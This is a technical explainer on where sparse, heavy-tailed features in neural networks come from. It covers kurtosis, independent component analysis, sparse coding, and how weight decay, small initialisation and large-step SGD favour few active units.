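# Sparse, heavy-tailed features in neural networks: where they come from and whether they are easier to interpret

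## What it means for a feature to be sparse, heavy-tailed or independent

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the resulting list is a *unit*, or neuron, and its value on a particular input is its *activation*. The weights start random, and training changes them in small steps to lower the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network does its task. The loss usually measures only the final output, so what the units in between come to respond to is a by-product of training.

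Researchers often find units in trained networks that stay at zero on most inputs and respond strongly to a few. Some of these units seem to track separate causes of the data, such as an edge at one angle in a photograph. They interest researchers who hope to explain a network in terms of its parts, because a person can name them. Whether the name is right and how training produced the unit are empirical questions. The literature on both questions uses "sparse" in at least three senses and "heavy-tailed" in two, and a result about one sense often doesn't apply to another.

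### Units, directions and superposition

The activations of a layer with $n$ units form a vector in $n$-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of an elephant in a picture. A feature doesn't need its own axis and may instead correspond to a *direction* in the space, given by $n$ fixed coefficients. The sum of the activations, weighted by these coefficients, is large when the property is present.

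Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, recall an old distinction between local coding, in which a single neuron stands for a concept, and distributed coding, in which a pattern across many neurons does. Take two features, elephant and ball, each present (1) or absent (0), and two units. A local code gives the first unit to the elephant and the second to the ball. A distributed code might set the first unit to elephant plus ball and the second to elephant minus ball. Both codes hold the same information, since half the sum of the two distributed units gives the elephant value back, but neither distributed unit represents a single feature. With a thousand features mixed this way instead of two, the code becomes a *dense distributed representation*, in which each feature involves many units and nearly every unit is active on nearly every input.

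In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Klindt and colleagues write the activations as $y = \Phi z$, where $z$ lists the strengths of $N$ features and each column of the matrix $\Phi$ is the direction of one feature in a layer of $M$ units. Their formal definition requires only that this map be linear and that some pairs of directions be non-orthogonal. When $N$ is larger than $M$, any linear map meets the second condition.

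Three features fit into a plane if their directions lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first is present, at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1 and a readout along either of the others gives $\cos 120° = -1/2$, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two are present together, each at strength 1, their readouts give 1/2 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if the features seldom occur together. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows how many dimensions $M$ are enough. If at most $K$ of the $N$ features are active at once, recovery succeeds with high probability once $M$ exceeds a constant times $K \log(N/K)$. For a million features with 50 active at a time, $K \log(N/K)$ is about 495. The guarantee assumes that one already knows the matrix $\Phi$ of feature directions, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for a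 real network, where one also has to learn the directions from the activations.

### Three kinds of sparsity

*AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) lists population, lifetime and connection sparsity as separate forms in the brain, and the same division applies to artificial networks. The first two describe activations, which can be laid out in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Lifetime sparsity* describes a column, and means that the unit is inactive on most inputs. *Population sparsity* describes a row, and means that most units are inactive on that input. *Weight sparsity*, the counterpart of connection sparsity, means that most of the network's weights are exactly or nearly zero.

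The simplest measure is the share of nonzero entries. For a list $x$ of length $n$ it is

$$\frac{\|x\|_0}{n} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } x_i \neq 0}{n}.$$

In a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit, where a filled cell means the unit is active on that input, the filled fraction of a column is the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active. The filled fraction of a row is the fraction of units that the input activates. The average over all columns equals the average over all rows, because both are the fraction of filled cells in the whole table. Lifetime sparsity, which is measured down columns, and population sparsity, which is measured across rows, can still be very different. Take 1,000 inputs and 100 units, with 1% of the cells filled. If all 100 units are active on the same ten inputs, every unit has high lifetime sparsity, but any input that activates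 one unit activates all of them. If instead one unit is active on every input and the other 99 are never active, every row has high population sparsity, but the only working unit has no lifetime sparsity.

Sparse weights do not guarantee sparse activity, either in a single unit over stimuli or across a population. A ReLU unit can have zero weights on 99% of its 1,000 inputs and still be active half the time, if its weighted sum is positive as often as it is negative. *Inhibition benefits neural system identification* reports the sparsity of weights, of single units over stimuli and of whole populations separately.

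Counting nonzero entries has an obvious weakness, which is that the count depends on where zero begins. ReLU units do reach exact zero, but many smoother functions hardly ever do, and real neurons are noisy. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* had to set a threshold of four spikes before it could count a recording site as active. Measures that take account of magnitudes avoid the threshold. One that neuroscientists use for responses that are never negative, and which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes over from Vinje and Gallant, is

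$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i (r_i^2/n)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

$S$ is 0 when all $n$ responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. If a unit is active on a fraction $p$ of a large set of inputs, always at the same strength, $S$ is about $1-p$, the fraction of inputs on which the unit is inactive. The same formula applies whether the $r_i$ are one unit's responses to $n$ stimuli or the responses of $n$ units to one stimulus.

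### Kurtosis, and what it does not show about tails

The measure that links sparsity to the theory of independent causes is *kurtosis*, the standardised fourth moment. For a variable $x$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}.$$

The fourth power gives rare large values a lot of weight, and the denominator removes the overall scale. A Gaussian (normal) variable has kurtosis 3 whatever its variance. *Excess kurtosis* subtracts that 3. Many papers, including the standard tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), use "kurtosis" to mean the version that is zero for a Gaussian, so readers have to check which version a reported number uses.

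Suppose a unit is exactly zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a value from a standard normal distribution. Its mean is zero. Its second moment is $p$, since the square averages 1 on the fraction $p$ of inputs where the unit is active, and its fourth moment is $3p$. The kurtosis is therefore $3p/p^2 = 3/p$. A unit active on every input has a kurtosis of 3, the Gaussian value, while one active on a tenth of inputs has 30 and one active on 1% has 300. For this kind of unit, kurtosis and lifetime sparsity determine each other.

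They are not the same in general, and neither determines the shape of the tail. Strictly, a variable is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls off as a power of $t$, roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, but the term is also used loosely for any variable with positive excess kurtosis. Hyvärinen and Oja use the loose sense when they describe such variables as typically having a "spiky" density with heavy tails. Their typical case is the Laplace distribution, which is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense because its density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.

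| Variable | Kurtosis | Excess kurtosis | How the tail falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 or −1, equally often | 1 | −2 | No tail: nothing lies beyond 1 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 0 | Faster than exponentially |
| Laplace | 6 | 3 | Exponentially |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 6 | As a power law, $t^{-5}$ |
| Zero 99% of the time, standard normal otherwise | 300 | 297 | As fast as the Gaussian's |

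The unit with kurtosis 300 is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Its chance of exceeding any large value is one hundredth of a standard Gaussian's. Its kurtosis is large because its many zeros shrink the variance, which the formula uses to scale the other values. The one power law in the table, by contrast, has a kurtosis of only 9. A power law with an exponent of 4 or less has no finite kurtosis, and the value computed from a sample keeps growing as the sample grows. A kurtosis computed from $N$ values also cannot exceed $N$, so a few dozen inputs are too few to recognise a unit that fires on one input in a hundred.

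Kurtosis, like the share of nonzero entries, can be computed over inputs for one unit or over units for one input. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, a study of neurons in the visual system, uses the same formula for both. It also warns that high population sparseness can be an artefact when neurons differ in their general level of activity. Suppose 1,000 units are all Gaussian over inputs, 999 with standard deviation 1 and one with standard deviation 100. Every unit has kurtosis 3 over inputs, and none is ever silent. But on an input where the large unit sits one standard deviation from zero, the kurtosis over the 1,000 units is above 800. That one badly scaled unit will produce high kurtosis on almost every input. To correct for such differences, the study divides each neuron's responses by that neuron's mean response before comparing across neurons.

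For weights the usual counterpart is the *inverse participation ratio*,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}.$$

If $k$ of the weights are equal in size and the rest are zero, the ratio is $1/k$, so its inverse is the number of weights that effectively contribute. The ratio runs from $1/n$, when all $n$ weights have the same magnitude, to 1, when only one weight is nonzero. For weights that average zero, it is the kurtosis over coordinates divided by $n$, so it is about $3/n$ for a random Gaussian weight vector. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) uses it to track whether a unit's weights have become *localised*, meaning large only in a small region of the image. The ratio does not depend on where the large weights are, so a high value is evidence of concentration, but checking that the large weights form a region requires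 looking at the weights themselves.

No single measure of sparsity is generally accepted. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six properties that a sensible measure ought to have. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, had all six. The Hoyer measure, which compares the sum of the absolute values with the length of the vector, lacked only invariance under cloning, the requirement that a list and two copies of it laid end to end count as equally sparse. The inverse participation ratio also fails that requirement, because duplicating the list halves the ratio. This matters little within one layer, but across layers of different widths it can make a difference in width look like a difference in sparsity.

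### Why a non-Gaussian direction hints at a single cause

Two variables are *uncorrelated* if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are *independent* if knowing one gives you no information about the other, or formally if their joint density factorises, $p(y_1,y_2) = p_1(y_1)\,p_2(y_2)$. Independence implies zero correlation, but not the reverse. In a counterexample from Hyvärinen and Oja, the pair $(y_1,y_2)$ is $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, each with probability 1/4. The correlation is zero, but $y_2$ is always zero when $y_1$ is nonzero. If the variables were independent, $\mathbb{E}[y_1^2 y_2^2]$ would equal $\mathbb{E}[y_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[y_2^2]$, but the first is 0 and the second is 1/4.

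Recovering causes from data is hard because variables can be uncorrelated without being independent. Suppose the data are linear mixtures $x = As$ of unknown independent sources $s$, as when two microphones each record a blend of two speakers. Infinitely many transformations make the outputs uncorrelated, because once the outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any rotation of them is also uncorrelated. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, gives one such transformation. If the sources are Gaussian, the data cannot reveal the original axes, because the joint density of independent Gaussians of equal variance is the same under every rotation.

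With non-Gaussian sources the axes do leave a trace, and the central limit theorem explains why. A sum of many independent terms, none of them dominant, is close to Gaussian whatever the individual terms look like. A mixture of sources therefore looks more Gaussian than a source does. Two rules in Hyvärinen and Oja's tutorial make this exact for kurtosis: for independent variables the fourth-order term behind excess kurtosis adds up, and multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ multiplies that term by $\alpha^4$. Let $y = \sum_i z_i s_i$ be a weighted sum of independent sources, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, with the weights scaled so that $\sum_i z_i^2 = 1$. Then

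$$\text{excess kurtosis of } y = \kappa \sum_i z_i^4 = \kappa \cdot \mathrm{IPR}(z).$$

The excess kurtosis of a direction equals the excess kurtosis of a single source times the inverse participation ratio of the mixture. If the sources are the 1% units of the earlier example, a direction that picks out one source has an excess kurtosis of 297, an equal blend of ten has 29.7, and an equal blend of a hundred has 2.97, about the same as a Laplace variable. An equal blend of ten thousand has 0.03 and is Gaussian for practical purposes. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this relationship to recover the sources. It searches for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian and takes those to be the sources, though it cannot determine their order, sign or scale. It requires that at most one source be Gaussian.

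The inference depends on the terms of the sum being independent, and it can go badly wrong when they are not. If a vector of independent Gaussians is multiplied by one shared factor that is 0 on 99% of inputs and 1 on the rest, as in the earlier table where all units fell silent together, every direction in the space has kurtosis 300, including every unit, though no direction is closer to a cause than any other. A direction points to a single cause when it is markedly less Gaussian than the directions around it, not merely when its kurtosis is high. The nonlinearity inside a unit can also produce false positives. A unit may add up a thousand unrelated inputs, get a Gaussian total, and pass on only what lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. It will be silent on 99% of inputs without having a single cause. Only a measurement taken before the nonlinearity would show the Gaussian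 total.

Independence and sparsity don't imply each other either. Independent sources that are always +1 or −1 are never zero, so they aren't sparse. ICA can still separate them because they are non-Gaussian, with negative rather than positive excess kurtosis.

### Edge filters from explicit objectives

Interest in these properties began with the visual cortex. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow wanted to know why many neurons in the primary visual area of cats and monkeys respond to an edge or bar at one orientation in one small part of the visual field. According to *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997), he thought of an edge as a "suspicious coincidence" in the image and of these neurons as the end result of *redundancy reduction*, a recoding of the image in which each neuron is as independent of the others as possible.

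Independence is linked to sparsity through entropy, the average information in a variable. For two outputs, $H(u_1,u_2) = H(u_1) + H(u_2) - I(u_1,u_2)$, where $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero only if the outputs are independent. If a code preserves the information in the image, the joint entropy $H(u_1,u_2)$ stays fixed, so lowering the separate entropies also lowers the dependence between outputs. One way for an output to have low entropy is to be near zero almost always. We can therefore search for independent outputs by searching for sparse ones, provided that each natural image consists of a few elements from a large stock.

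In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, put that conjecture to work. Their method, *sparse coding*, treats an image $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, which are small image patterns, with coefficients $a_i$ that change from image to image. It minimises

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

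The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ the scale. For $S(x)$ they tried $-e^{-x^2}$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$, with similar results. All three give a larger penalty when activity is spread over several coefficients than when the same activity is in one. With $\log(1+x^2)$, for example, the penalty is $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ for the pair $(1,1)$ and $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for $(\sqrt{2},0)$, which has the same length. Learning alternates between finding the coefficients that minimize $E$ for each image and slightly adjusting the basis functions to reduce $E$ averaged over many images.

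Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they were not orthogonal. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, using about 400,000 presentations. The great majority of the functions became small, oriented patterns at various scales, much like the receptive fields of cortical cells. The kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7.0 with random basis functions to 20 after training, and their entropy fell from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. PCA uses only pairwise correlations, which do not capture lines and edges, so on similar images it gives patterns that cover the whole patch and mostly do not resemble the receptive fields of any known cortical cells.

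Bell and Sejnowski aimed for independence instead. Their ICA algorithm adjusts a square matrix of filters to maximise the joint entropy of the outputs after an S-shaped function is applied to them. Under suitable conditions, this minimises the mutual information between outputs. On 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four natural scenes, it produced 144 filters, most of them localised and oriented. The mean excess kurtosis of their outputs was 10.04. On the same data, the figure was 3.74 for PCA filters, which only decorrelate the outputs, and 4.5 for a third set, which also only decorrelate but are each local to a pixel. Even the PCA figure is well above zero, so positive excess kurtosis is easy to get with natural images, and a filter set's kurtosis is informative only when compared with that of other filters on the same data.

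The similarity between the filters from the two objectives is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the ICA algorithm had a preference for sparsity built in. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that their choice of squashing function amounts to assuming that the sources have positive excess kurtosis. They add that a version without this assumption would find a few sources with negative excess kurtosis, but most would still have positive excess kurtosis, which suggests that the sparsity comes largely from the images. Unlike this form of ICA, which yields exactly as many filters as there are pixels, sparse coding can use more basis functions than the image has dimensions. It also does not force the coefficients to be independent or even uncorrelated.

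In both cases, though, the objective explicitly includes the preference. The loss of an ordinary image classifier only penalises wrong labels and includes no term for sparsity or independence. Yet *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) points out that localised filters also appear in classifiers trained without an explicit sparsity term, such as in the first layer of the image classifier AlexNet. What in the data or the training procedure produces features that look so much like the ones these methods find?

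## Theory: how weight decay and gradient descent favour few units

Most training recipes use *weight decay*, which adds a penalty on the sum of all squared weights to the loss. In a linear model this penalty shrinks the weights without making any of them exactly zero, but in a ReLU network it can set all the weights of many units to zero. Gradient descent can have a similar effect without any penalty. This is an example of *implicit regularisation*, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the loss. The theorems on both effects mostly concern the number of units *in use*, meaning those with nonzero weights, regardless of how often they are active.

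### Why squared weight decay acts like an L1 penalty

Take a network with one hidden layer of $K$ ReLU units and a single output,

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x - b_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $w_k$ holds the input weights of unit $k$, $b_k$ is its threshold and $a_k$ is its output weight. Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k (a_k^2 + \|w_k\|^2)$ to the loss, with $\lambda$ setting its strength.

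The ReLU satisfies $\sigma(\gamma t) = \gamma\,\sigma(t)$ for any positive $\gamma$. If we multiply a unit's input weights and threshold by $\gamma$ and divide its output weight by $\gamma$, the function $f$ stays exactly the same. The penalty does change, because the unit now costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\gamma^2\|w\|^2 + a^2/\gamma^2\right).$$

This penalty is smallest when its two terms are equal, where it equals $|a|\,\|w\|$. For example, a unit with $\|w\| = 4$ and $a = 1$ has a penalty of 8.5. Halving the input weights and doubling the output weight reduces the penalty to 4 without changing the function.

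A network that minimises the loss plus the penalty must therefore have $\|w_k\| = |a_k|$ for every unit, since otherwise rescaling a unit would lower the penalty without changing the loss. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, call this the neural balance theorem. At the minimum, the penalty thus equals $\lambda\sum_k |a_k|\,\|w_k\|$. Rescaling every unit so that its input weights have length 1 moves its whole strength $c_k$ into the output weight, and the sum becomes $\lambda\sum_k |c_k|$, where $\sum_k |c_k|$ is the *L1 norm* of the strengths. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this equivalence the "secret sparsity of weight decay" and extends it to any layer of a deep network whose activation functions rescale as the ReLU does. According to Parhi and Nowak, an early version appeared in 1998 but became well known only after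 its rediscovery in 2015.

An L1 penalty produces exact zeros because its slope doesn't shrink near zero. Suppose that raising a unit's strength from zero would lower the loss at a rate $g$. The L1 penalty increases at a constant rate $\lambda$, so if $g$ is less than $\lambda$ the strength stays at zero. A squared penalty on the strength has zero slope at zero, so any unit that helps at all ends up with some strength.

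Splitting a unit into identical copies doesn't change the L1 penalty, though. The penalty is the same for one unit of strength 1, two identical units of strength 1/2, or a thousand of strength 1/1000. It does discourage using several *different* directions when one would do. Suppose two units both have output weight 1 and threshold zero, their input weights are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and each training input activates either both or neither. Their total penalty is 2. A single unit with input weights $(1,1)$ gives the same output on every training input, and its penalty is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. So weight decay limits the number of distinct directions, but a network can still have a low penalty with hundreds of working units that duplicate one another.

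With a single input variable, each unit adds one kink to the graph of $f$, and $|a_k||w_k|$ is the size of the change in slope at that kink. The penalty is the sum of these sizes. Parhi and Nowak report that some optimal solution always has fewer kinks than there are training examples, provided the network also has an unpenalised linear term. Other optimal solutions can have more.

In deeper networks, copies can increase the weight decay penalty. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) shows that in a network of many parallel $L$-layer subnetworks, weight decay penalises each subnetwork by its strength raised to the power $2/L$. With two layers this is the L1 penalty again. With four layers the penalty is the square root of the strength, so splitting a subnetwork of strength 1 into two of strength 1/2 raises the total penalty from 1 to 1.41.

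All of this describes the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say in *PathProx* that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that the theory allows. Each step of ordinary weight decay multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1, which by itself never makes them exactly zero. The *PathProx* algorithm works directly on the products $\|w\|\,\|v\|$, where $v$ is the vector of a unit's output weights, and has a thresholding step that sets weak units to zero. It reaches sparse solutions much faster than standard training.

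### Diagonal linear networks and the size of the starting weights

The *diagonal linear network* is the simplest model in which gradient descent favours sparsity without a penalty. It has one hidden unit per input variable, no nonlinearity, and no connections between different variables. Its output is $\sum_j u_j v_j x_j$, so it computes a linear function with coefficients $\beta_j = u_j v_j$. Ordinary linear regression can represent every function this network can, but training the network adjusts $u$ and $v$ instead of $\beta$, which changes the solution gradient descent finds when many fit the data.

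Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, set out the standard analysis, due largely to Woodworth and colleagues in 2020. Start with $u_j = \sqrt{2}\,\alpha$ and $v_j = 0$, so that every coefficient begins at zero, and take infinitely small steps, a limit known as *gradient flow*. The difference $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ then stays at $2\alpha^2$ throughout training, and a little algebra gives

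$$\frac{d\beta_j}{dt} = -2\sqrt{\beta_j^2 + \alpha^4}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_j}.$$

If $\alpha$ is large, the square root is close to $\alpha^2$ for every coefficient, so $\beta$ follows ordinary gradient descent. Starting from zero, it ends at the solution with the smallest *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. If $\alpha$ is tiny, a coefficient soon changes at a speed proportional to its own size, so growth is exponential. A coefficient with a modestly larger gradient then gets far ahead of the others, and the model may fit the training data before the rest have moved much. In the limit $\alpha \to 0$, gradient flow ends at the solution with the smallest L1 norm.

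Suppose there is one training example, which requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two coefficients. Every point on this line fits perfectly. The point with the smallest L1 norm is $(0, 1)$, since a unit of $w_2$ contributes twice as much as a unit of $w_1$. Its L1 norm is 1, against 2 for $(2, 0)$. The point with the smallest L2 norm is $(0.4, 0.8)$, whose squares sum to 0.8 instead of 1. Between the two limits, gradient flow minimises a function called the *hyperbolic entropy*,

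$$\psi(\beta) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left[\beta_j\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{\beta_j}{\alpha^2}\right) - \sqrt{\beta_j^2 + \alpha^4} + \alpha^2\right],$$

which is nearly quadratic for coefficients much smaller than $\alpha^2$ and nearly proportional to $|\beta_j|$ for much larger ones. Solving the example with this function gives the following end points.

| Starting scale $\alpha$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
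|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.379 | 0.811 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.996 |

At $\alpha = 0.01$, $w_2$ ends at about 10,000 times $\alpha^2$, while $w_1$ has reached only about 70 times $\alpha^2$.

The same division appears in nonlinear networks. In *lazy* training, the weights start large and stay close to their random initial values. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains that the hidden layer then acts as a fixed random expansion of the input, and that most of the learning happens in the output weights. In *rich* training, the weights start small and change a lot, so the hidden units come to reflect the task.

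With small starting weights, many units may never come into use. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, describe training in stages. At first the weights stay near zero but turn towards particular directions, and in experiments the input and output weights of many units go to zero. The loss then alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops, with a new group of units becoming active at each drop. The plateaus occur near *saddle points*, where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction. Kumar and Haupt prove that gradient flow started close enough to one of these sparse saddle points stays near it while the small weights converge in direction. They observe, but do not prove, that training moves from one such point to the next, and a proof for deeper networks remains an open problem.

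### Gradient noise and large steps

Very small starting weights make training slow, and practitioners rarely use them. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) proposes a route to sparsity that is closer to ordinary practice. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. The paper shows that this is equivalent to using all the examples while adding random noise to their labels, with a noise variance proportional to the current training loss. The noise normally shrinks as the loss falls. With large steps, however, the weights jump back and forth across a valley in the loss, which keeps the loss above zero, so the noise persists.

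In a diagonal linear network, the noise in $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j$ and the noise in $v_j$ to $u_j$. Such multiplicative noise tends to shrink the values it acts on. For example, if each step multiplies a number by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average stays constant, but one step of each kind leaves it at 0.75 of its former value, so after many steps it is almost always close to zero. The gradient counteracts this shrinkage only for the coefficients that the data require. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for a similar noisy process and under conditions that make sparse recovery possible, the unneeded coefficients shrink to zero exponentially fast. This argument doesn't depend on the noise having power-law tails, which is a separate hypothesis about SGD.

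For other networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise shrinks the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight, taken over the training examples. The derivatives for a ReLU unit's weights are zero on every example that does not activate the unit, so the noise should favour units that few examples activate. Unlike the results on weight decay, this conjecture is about lifetime sparsity.

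Their experiments partly support it. They trained DenseNets, a type of deep image classifier, without weight decay, and measured the fraction of activations in a layer that were both nonzero and distinct. Late in the network, this fraction was typically 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. The measure counts units with correlations of at least 0.95 as one, so the drop reflects both inactive and duplicate units. In a small regression task with 100 units and 12 data points, however, they traced the simplification to zero activations rather than zero weights. Noise seems essential, since gradient descent on the full data with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution. Larger steps also improved accuracy, cutting the error on the CIFAR-100 image set from 60% to 35% in the basic setting, but the paper leaves open whether sparsity caused the improvement.

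### Newer results: large learning rates, mirror flow and width collapse

Sanyal and colleagues study large steps in a diagonal linear network without relying on noise. With finite steps, $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ no longer stays constant, because each step multiplies it by $1 - z_j^2$, where $z_j$ is the learning rate times the gradient for coefficient $j$. A step with $z_j = 0.5$ removes a quarter of it, while one with $z_j = 0.1$ removes only 1%. It is as if each coefficient had started at its own, smaller scale. If the coefficients that a sparse solution needs have the larger gradients, their scales shrink most, which raises the penalty on them relative to the others and can lead to a denser solution. In 2023, Even and colleagues had already described this effect, the *Gain*.

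The 2026 paper adds a second effect, the *Drift*, which pushes each coefficient in a particular direction. It builds up early in training, while successive gradients have the same sign, and largely cancels once the weights start to oscillate. Depending on its direction, it can offset the Gain and restore the sparse solution or move the weights further from it, so a large learning rate has no fixed effect on sparsity, even in this very simple model. In two illustrative runs with learning rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the smaller rate gave the sparser result. The paper's main theorem bounds the distance between the trained solution and a sparse target, assuming that training converges and that the data satisfy a standard condition from compressed sensing.

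Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, vary the training rule instead. *Mirror flow* generalises gradient flow by using a function chosen in advance to set how distances between weight settings count. Squared length gives gradient flow, and the hyperbolic entropy is another choice. Their theorems cover classifiers whose output scales as a power of the weights, trained with an exponential loss on data that the network can separate. In this setting the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest *margin* relative to the size of the weights. The margin is the smallest score in favour of the right label on any training example. The training rule determines which norm measures the size of the weights: L1 for the hyperbolic entropy, L2 for gradient flow, and L3 for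 a rule based on cubes of the weights.

In a two-layer network, the hyperbolic entropy leads to few units in use and the cubic rule to many. Both rules changed the hidden features substantially, so rich training doesn't guarantee that a network uses few units. The rescaling argument from weight decay suggests why the two rules differ. *Nonconvex regularization for sparse neural networks* (2020) extends that argument to other exponents. If the penalty raises the sizes of the input and output weights to the power $p$, the smallest penalty for a unit of strength $c$, over all ways of scaling its weights, is $|c|^{p/2}$. Splitting one unit into two half-strength copies then multiplies the total penalty by 1.41 for $p = 1$, 1 for $p = 2$, and 0.71 for $p = 3$. Jacobs and Montúfar also show that convergence can be exponentially slow, in which case a real training run would stop long before reaching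 its limit.

*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) addresses the gap between the minimum under weight decay and what training finds. It studies SGD with weight decay and added noise in a two-layer ReLU network, taking the width to infinity and then the noise to zero. In this limit, the input weights and thresholds collapse onto at most $2\mathcal{P} - 1$ distinct directions, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. No two of these directions have the same pattern of positive, zero and negative responses to the training inputs, as the example of merging $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ suggests. The proof doesn't require special data, such as mutually orthogonal inputs, which most earlier proofs of such a collapse during training needed.

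The bound is finite but rarely small. When the inputs have at least as many dimensions as examples and are not specially aligned, a flat boundary can divide the examples in every possible way, so $\mathcal{P}$ grows exponentially with the number of examples. In the paper's illustration, which uses 1,000 units and only two input dimensions, the directions do collapse to a small number.

### How the nonlinearity determines the code

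Counting directions doesn't show how a network divides its task among its units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, answer this question for wide, fully connected classifiers. They study a probability distribution over all weight settings rather than a single training run. The most probable settings fit the training data and have small weights. Sampling from this distribution corresponds to training for a long time with weight decay and added noise. They let the number of units $N$ and the number of training examples go to infinity together. To force rich training, they divide the output by $N$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{N}$, so that random features contribute too little to the output and the hidden units have to adapt to the task.

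Their basic test has three classes, containing half, a quarter and a quarter of the examples. The inputs are mutually orthogonal, and the class labels are random. The outcome depends on the hidden units' activation function.

| Hidden units | Coding scheme | What the units do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Analog | Every unit responds to all classes, with graded strengths |
| Sigmoidal (S-shaped, between 0 and 1) | Redundant | Large groups of units share the same on–off pattern over the classes |
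| ReLU | Sparse | Three units respond to one class each, and the rest carry little information about the class |

In a linear network, nothing favours individual units, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates and adjusting the output weights to match changes neither the function nor the sum of squared weights. The output weights therefore follow a Gaussian distribution, and the code is a smooth mixture. Applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately breaks this symmetry, so the choice of coordinates matters. Sigmoidal units can't exceed 1, so no single unit can have much influence and many must contribute. In one version of the task, they formed four groups, responding to classes 1 and 2, classes 1 and 3, classes 2 and 3, or all three. The groups changed when van Meegen and Sompolinsky changed the numerical targets for incorrect classes.

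ReLU activations have no upper limit. A few units reach activations and output weights of order $\sqrt{N}$, and the product of the two cancels the division by $N$. The L1 argument alone doesn't explain why only one unit per class does this, since several copies would have the same L1 penalty. The probability of a solution also depends on how many similar weight settings surround it, which the penalty doesn't measure.

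Comparing networks by their kernels, a common method, would miss these differences. The *kernel* of a layer measures how similar its activations are for two inputs $x$ and $x'$, by averaging the product of activations $h_i$ over units: $K(x,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i(x)\,h_i(x')$. In a layer of 500 units, the kernel is 1 if a single unit has activation $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ on both inputs and the rest are at 0, and it is also 1 if all 500 units have activation 1. The three networks have similar kernels, with high similarity within each class, although their units behave in completely different ways. Rotating the hidden activations would also leave the kernel unchanged, but someone inspecting single units could no longer see the code.

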